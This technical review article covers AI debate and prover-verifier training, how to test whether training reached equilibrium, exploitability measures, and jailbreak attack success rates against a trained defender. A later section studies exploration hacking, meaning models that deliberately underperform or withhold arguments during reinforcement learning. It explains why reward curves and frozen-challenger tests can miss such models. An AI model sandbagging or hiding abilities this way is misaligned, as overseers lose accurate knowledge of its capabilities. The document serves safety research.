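When run directly against the finished defender, two established attack methods that write readable prompts succeeded 7% and 10% of the time, down from 45% and 49% before training. Another established method, which searches for unreadable strings, still succeeded 25% of the time, slightly more often than against a rival defence. Such strings were outside the game the models played in training, because a penalty kept the attacker close to ordinary language.

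Play had clearly become strong, but these figures do not establish an equilibrium. The proof that the game has a unique equilibrium covers only policies written out as tables, and the standard attacks may be far from a best response. Training also reduced the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that a Llama-based defender answered helpfully, from 99% to 70%.

### Past opponents and the causes of instability

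Averaging makes each player's opponent appear to change more slowly. A more direct method is to keep old opponents in training. Kirchner and colleagues do this with solutions from earlier provers, and the decoupled game gives each round's examples twice the weight of the previous round's. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, also trained against a league of past versions, because a player that faces only the latest opponent can forget how to beat older ones.

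An informal experiment in 2026 compared several ways of choosing training opponents for two tic-tac-toe networks, one playing X and the other O. When each trained only against the other's current version, play was unstable and ended up the weakest of the methods tested. In a second method, each network was trained to maximise its average score against four opponents chosen at random from the saved versions. Training was mostly smooth, but with sudden drops and jumps. The best results came from choosing four opponents the same way but training only against the strongest. Nobody has published a comparable test for language-model debate, where storing many copies of a large network is expensive.

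The tic-tac-toe result shows that training can be unstable even when the game is easy to solve. Tic-tac-toe has fewer than 6,000 reachable positions, and backward induction solves it in a fraction of a second, so the instability came from the training method and not from the complexity of the game. Before treating an unstable debate run as evidence of computational hardness, researchers would have to rule out causes such as the step size, the choice of opponents, the judge, and too little exploration. They would also need to see the failure persist across good algorithms and grow with the size of the problem, as it did in the parity experiments with single networks. No experiment on debate or prover-verifier games has yet shown that pattern.

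## Checking that training has reached an equilibrium

No efficient method finds an equilibrium in every game, but a particular training run may end at one, and a developer would need to recognise it. The developer can check for a stationary point using gradients alone, but confirming a global equilibrium requires solving a new optimisation problem for each player.

### Slopes and curvature

The stationarity test on the box [0,1]^d compares Alice's position with every other point in the box, but it does not require trying each one. If her slope gᵢ in coordinate xᵢ is positive, her best move in that coordinate is to 0, for an estimated gain of gᵢxᵢ; if it is negative, her best move is to 1, for an estimated gain of |gᵢ|(1 − xᵢ). The sum of these gains over all coordinates is her largest estimated gain from moving anywhere in the box, and a similar sum works for Bob. With exact gradients, the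 check takes little more computation than one training step, whereas finding a pair that passes can take exponentially many queries.

Gradients estimated from sampled debates are noisy, and the noise makes them longer, on average, than the true gradient. When the weights are unbounded and the test is just the gradient's length, two independent batches of debates can remove this bias. If the batches give estimates u and v, the expected value of u · v is the squared length of the true gradient.

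A pair can pass this test even when a player could gain by moving, because the test ignores curvature. In the earlier example f = (x − y)², both slopes are zero at x = y = 0.5, but f curves upwards in Bob's variable, so he gains by moving either way. A second-order test would catch this, because it also requires that f does not curve downwards in any direction Alice can move, or upwards in any direction Bob can move. Away from the edges of the box, this means checking the eigenvalues of a matrix of second derivatives for each player, which takes polynomial time. A large network's matrix is too big to store, but standard methods can estimate its extreme eigenvalues from matrix-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a few gradients.

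When variables are at their bounds, the difficulty of checking for an equilibrium depends on how it is defined. Kontogiannis and colleagues compare two definitions for a single player who minimises f. The looser one ignores any direction that moves a variable away from its bound, and checking it takes polynomial time. The stricter one covers every permitted direction in which f does not initially rise. With many variables, checking it is coNP-hard, so no efficient check exists unless P = NP. For example, f = −x₁x₂ passes the looser test at (0, 0) because both variables are at their bounds, yet raising both together lowers f. If f has a term for every pair of variables, the checker may have to search for a combination to raise together. This difficulty does not arise for unbounded weights.

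Even passing a second-order test does not establish that a point is a local optimum. The functions x⁴ and −x⁴ both have zero slope and zero curvature at 0, but only x⁴ has a minimum there. According to *Complexity aspects of local minima and related notions* (2020), deciding whether a given point is a local minimum is already NP-hard for polynomials of degree four, while the second-order check is computationally easy at every degree.

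A developer can use a test that rejects some genuine equilibria, as long as it never accepts a false one. Kontogiannis and colleagues give such a test for games in which both players share one cost function. Recognising every local equilibrium in these games can be coNP-hard, but their test efficiently checks a condition that guarantees a point is a local equilibrium. Finding a point that meets the condition is still hard in the worst case.

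### Exploitability

A global equilibrium has to withstand changes of any size, so checking it requires each player's best response. With f(x, y) as Bob's average payoff, he could gain max over y′ of f(x, y′), minus f(x, y). Alice could gain f(x, y), minus the lowest payoff to which she could hold him. When we add the two gains, the current payoff cancels, and exploitability is

E(x, y) = max over y′ of f(x, y′) − min over x′ of f(x′, y).

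This number is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out that nobody needs to know the payoff at equilibrium to calculate it. (They call this total NashConv and use "exploitability" for the average per player.)

In the code debate with the judge who falls for bluffs about correct code, Bob gets −0.6 for testing when the code is correct and +0.8 when it is flawed. For bluffing, he gets +0.6 when the code is correct and −1.0 when it is flawed.

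| Alice submits flawed code | Bob tests | Most Bob could earn | Least Alice could hold him to | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Always | +0.60 | −0.60 | 1.20 |
| 40% of the time | Always | −0.04 | −0.60 | 0.56 |
| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 40% of the time | 53⅓% of the time | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0 |

Only the last pair is an equilibrium, and it is not an honest one, so zero exploitability alone does not establish honesty.

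For a table of this size, checking a pair of strategies is easier than finding the equilibrium, because it requires only the average payoff of each row and column, not a linear program. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* uses this to train a language model without equilibrium labels. The model proposes strategies for both players and receives a reward of 1 minus their exploitability. Exploitability is also a steadier target than the equilibrium. If all the payoffs in a table shrink towards zero in proportion, exploitability shrinks with them. The equilibrium stays the same until the payoffs reach exactly zero, where every strategy is an equilibrium and a solver's answer can jump.

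For neural networks, finding the maximum and finding the minimum in the formula are both nonconvex problems, which are NP-hard to solve globally in the worst case. It is easier to show that training has not reached an equilibrium than to confirm that it has, because anyone who has weights that do better can run debates to show this, while there is no general short proof that better weights don't exist.

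### What a failed challenger shows

The practical substitute for a best response is a trained challenger. A developer freezes one player and trains a new opponent to beat it. If this yields a challenger ŷ for Bob's side and x̂ for Alice's, then

f(x, ŷ) − f(x̂, y) ≤ E(x, y),

because no challenger does better than a best response. A successful challenger therefore refutes equilibrium, as the trained opponents of KataGo did. A failed one may only have been badly trained.

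Timbers and colleagues measured how much exploitability a challenger can miss. Their challenger combined reinforcement learning with a search that had access to the frozen player's strategy. In Leduc poker, a tiny version of the game, it found 86% of the exploitability of a random player when it used a neural network, and over 99% when it stored its values in a table. They then tried a simplified form of no-limit hold'em with about 4 × 10¹³ distinguishable situations, using opponents simple enough that their true exploitability was known. Against a player who always calls, the challenger found only 69% (1.61 of 2.33 big blinds per game). An older method built on poker rules of thumb found 99% against that player but only 65% against a random one, where the learned challenger found 99%. It is therefore better to use several different challengers, and even the highest score among them is only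 a lower bound on the player's exploitability.

Playing against a strong opponent is an even worse test. In Leduc, a near-equilibrium program beat one learned player by 0.72 points per game, while a best response would have beaten that player by about 2.4 points per game, averaged over the two seats.

A developer could train the players to minimize measured exploitability directly. *ApproxED* (2023) does this with learned best responses and reports better results than earlier methods in several small continuous games, where those methods often cycle or diverge. But when the measure is a lower bound, the players can also reduce it by finding strategies that the learned challenger fails to exploit. The final check should therefore use a new challenger that was not used in training.

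Nobody knows the true exploitability in debate, but a developer can deliberately train flaws into other copies of Alice. If the same challenger training reliably finds those flaws, its failure against the real Alice is better evidence that Alice is hard to exploit. Timbers and colleagues also suggest recording how much training a challenger needs, since a player with one obscure weakness can be as exploitable as one who always resigns. The extra steps that the sneaky translator needed in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* are one such measure. The translators and the verifier in that game also trained on separate halves of the problems, so the verifier could not resist the attack just by memorising answers to the problems used in it.

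### Exploration hacking and the signs of convergence

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines exploration hacking as strategically altering exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the result. Under its formal definition, the model almost never produces the behaviour that training is meant to reinforce, although it is able to. Evidence of that ability could be, for example, that the model produces the behaviour when the prompt is reworded. According to UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a debater might be able to find the counterargument that exposes a flaw but avoid using it, so that the debate reaches the wrong conclusion.

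Jang and colleagues built models that deliberately underperformed on selected tasks. Reinforcement learning failed to bring back the hidden abilities, while the models kept their performance on related tasks. Monitors that read the models' reasoning, or only their actions, could detect them, as could tests that added noise to their weights. Fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored the abilities. Current frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing exploration if they know enough about their training, but Jang and colleagues conclude that these models rarely act on such plans. The experiments show that this failure is possible, but they don't show that ordinary debate training produces it.

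Diminishing returns are the main sign of convergence in the safety case, but they would be weak evidence that a model isn't holding back. If a model avoids all the rewarded behaviour, its reward curve stays flat, as if training had failed. But if it avoids only the best behaviour, the curve rises and levels off, much as it would in an ordinary successful run.

The other sign of equilibrium that Buhl and colleagues propose is that outputs look reasonable. Checking for this would catch a run that collapsed into nonsense, or the incoherent subclaims in Guan and Hou's experiment, but would miss a persuasive wrong answer. It could also miss a model that held back selectively, because the model could still give sensible answers on every topic it had no reason to avoid.

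A third proposal is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If her reward does not fall much, Buhl and colleagues count this as evidence that she was not exploration hacking. But the test measures only what Bob could gain. In the original code debate, where the judge isn't fooled, suppose Alice always submits flawed code and Bob always tests it. He earns 0.8 and cannot do better, so training him further changes nothing and Alice passes the test. Yet she could gain 1.4 by submitting correct code. A complete test must also freeze Bob and train Alice.

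Even then, a challenger that starts as a copy of the debater may hold back in the same way, and its failure would look like equilibrium. Using a challenger from a different model family would make this less likely, as would fine-tuning the challenger on strong critiques from another source before its reinforcement learning begins. However, such critiques may not exist for questions beyond human ability.

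### What an exploration guarantee would have to show

For Bob, an exploration guarantee would have to establish that

max over y′ of f(x, y′) − f(x, y) ≤ δ

for some small δ, where y′ ranges over all the policies that feasible training could produce. Alice needs the corresponding bound. Buhl and colleagues regard this as easier to define than the absence of scheming, because it concerns only missed reward. It also makes no difference to the bound whether the model withheld a good argument or never learned it.

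Most of the proposed measurements give a lower bound on the missed reward, when an upper bound is needed. UK AISI suggests sampling n answers from a trusted model and keeping the best. If the trusted model finds a winning reply 1% of the time, 100 samples will include at least one about 63% of the time. A supposedly stronger debater that never finds such replies is missing reward. But the method cannot reveal arguments that the trusted model cannot produce, so it gives only a lower bound, as a trained challenger does. Another suggestion is to train a model to predict the returns to further exploration. Its predictions could exceed what anyone has observed, but someone would have to show that they are reliable for strategies nobody has seen.

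Buhl and colleagues expect that an adequate guarantee will require new methods for examining the network's internals. One idea is to use the structure of the weights to search for extra training data that would have an unusually large effect on the reward. For now, experiments can measure how often a proposed test fails to detect a model known to be performing below its ability. Brown, Kirch and colleagues tried to build such models for debate by making debaters persistently underperform on some topics but not others.

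A guarantee would not rule out every form of exploration hacking. Jang and colleagues include under that term a model that earns almost the maximum reward but steers training towards a policy its developers did not intend. Such a model would satisfy the bound because it forgoes very little reward. Ruling it out would require showing that every approximate equilibrium of the game is honest.

### Reading success from the prover's payoff

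Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a stronger claim for prover-estimator debate, in which Alice breaks her answer into subclaims and Bob estimates their probabilities. They write that "one can read off whether training has succeeded" from Alice's expected payoff.

Suppose the stability parameter is ρ = 2 and arguments have depth d = 2. Alice can secure a payoff of 1/2³ = 0.125 by answering every question correctly with stable arguments. If she answers only 60% of questions correctly, the soundness theorem guarantees that some estimator can limit her payoff to 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.075, plus a small error η. A payoff near 0.125 therefore seems to indicate correct answers.

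But the theorem guarantees only that such an estimator exists, and training may not have found it. Suppose Bob started as a copy of the same model as Alice and makes the same mistakes, so he always gives probability 1 to her answer. She then gets the full opening reward of 0.125 on every question, whether she is right or wrong. In the later rounds she can say that his estimates are about right, which doesn't change her payoff. Her payoff is exactly 0.125 with 40% of her answers wrong.

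The reading works if Bob is close to his best response. Let V be Alice's measured payoff, P the share of questions she answers correctly, and α the most that a better estimator could take from her. The soundness theorem then gives V ≤ P/ρ^(d+1) + η + α, or

P ≥ ρ^(d+1) · (V − η − α).

If V = 0.12 and both η and α are 0.002, at least 92.8% of Alice's answers are correct. If α could be as large as 0.05, the guarantee falls to 54.4%. A payoff well above 0.125 is a warning that Bob is not nearly optimal, because Alice could not earn it if he were. A low payoff may mean that Alice's answers are wrong, or that she has only unstable arguments for correct ones.

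Sampling error also matters. If the payoff of a single debate has a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging about 1,600 debates gives a standard error of 0.0125, a quarter of the gap between 0.125 and 0.075. At depth 10, the same gap in correctness changes the payoff by only about 0.0002, so reducing the standard error to a quarter of that change takes about 100 million debates.

### Certificates weaker than equilibrium

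The inequality for P, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use in their proof about Stackelberg equilibria, depends only on how close Bob is to a best response. It doesn't require an equilibrium, so it applies even if Alice was cycling throughout training. A developer could freeze Alice, train Bob against her, and measure the payoff. Only Bob is then learning, so the min-max theorems do not apply.

The developer still needs an upper bound on α, and challengers supply only lower bounds. The upper bound must also cover estimators as powerful as the one in the theorem. If Bob's network is too small to represent that estimator, Bob can still concede too much even if his network is the best possible for its size.

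Li and colleagues' protocol uses a fixed Bob, which removes this problem for arguments with exact rules. Bob catches any wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ per run, so Alice's error rate is at most ρᵈ times the rate at which she loses. If ρ = 2, d = 2 and Alice loses 1% of runs, she is wrong on at most 4% of questions, apart from sampling error.

Another option is to test only a finite list of changes to each player's strategy. Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games*, give an algorithm that efficiently finds a distribution over strategies from which no listed change gains a player more than ε on average, even when the game is nonconvex. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, but the work in each round grows in proportion to the length. For debate, the list might include "concede the weakest step"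 or "quote the disputed line in full". It could not include "give the correct answer" on questions where nobody knows how to find it.

Cai and colleagues also show that ordinary online gradient descent achieves a local version of this guarantee, in which the modifications are small shifts in a fixed direction. But the guarantee covers the whole training history and is weak enough that a cycling run can satisfy it. In the earlier run of the game f(x, y) = xy, Bob's first 100 positions averaged 0.12, so shifting all of Alice's positions by 0.1 in the same direction would have gained her only about 0.012 per round. She could often have gained several times as much by choosing the direction separately each round.

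Spot checks can measure Alice's accuracy whether or not training has reached an equilibrium. If she answers 300 randomly chosen questions and gets every one right, we can be 95% confident that her error rate on such questions is below 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time. Questions with known answers can also expose the Bob who agrees with everything, since he would give probability 1 to Alice's wrong answers.

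This bound applies only to the population from which the developer drew the questions. Buhl and colleagues caution that results in checkable fields such as mathematics may not carry over to other fields. It would help to draw the questions at random from real use and pay experts to settle each one, provided the model could not tell which answers they would check, though the experts would be unable to settle some questions. UK AISI is also concerned that an advanced model might strategically control where its few errors fall. At an error rate of 1%, 10,000 answers contain about 100 mistakes, and the bound is the same whether they are scattered at random or fall on the 100 questions that matter most.
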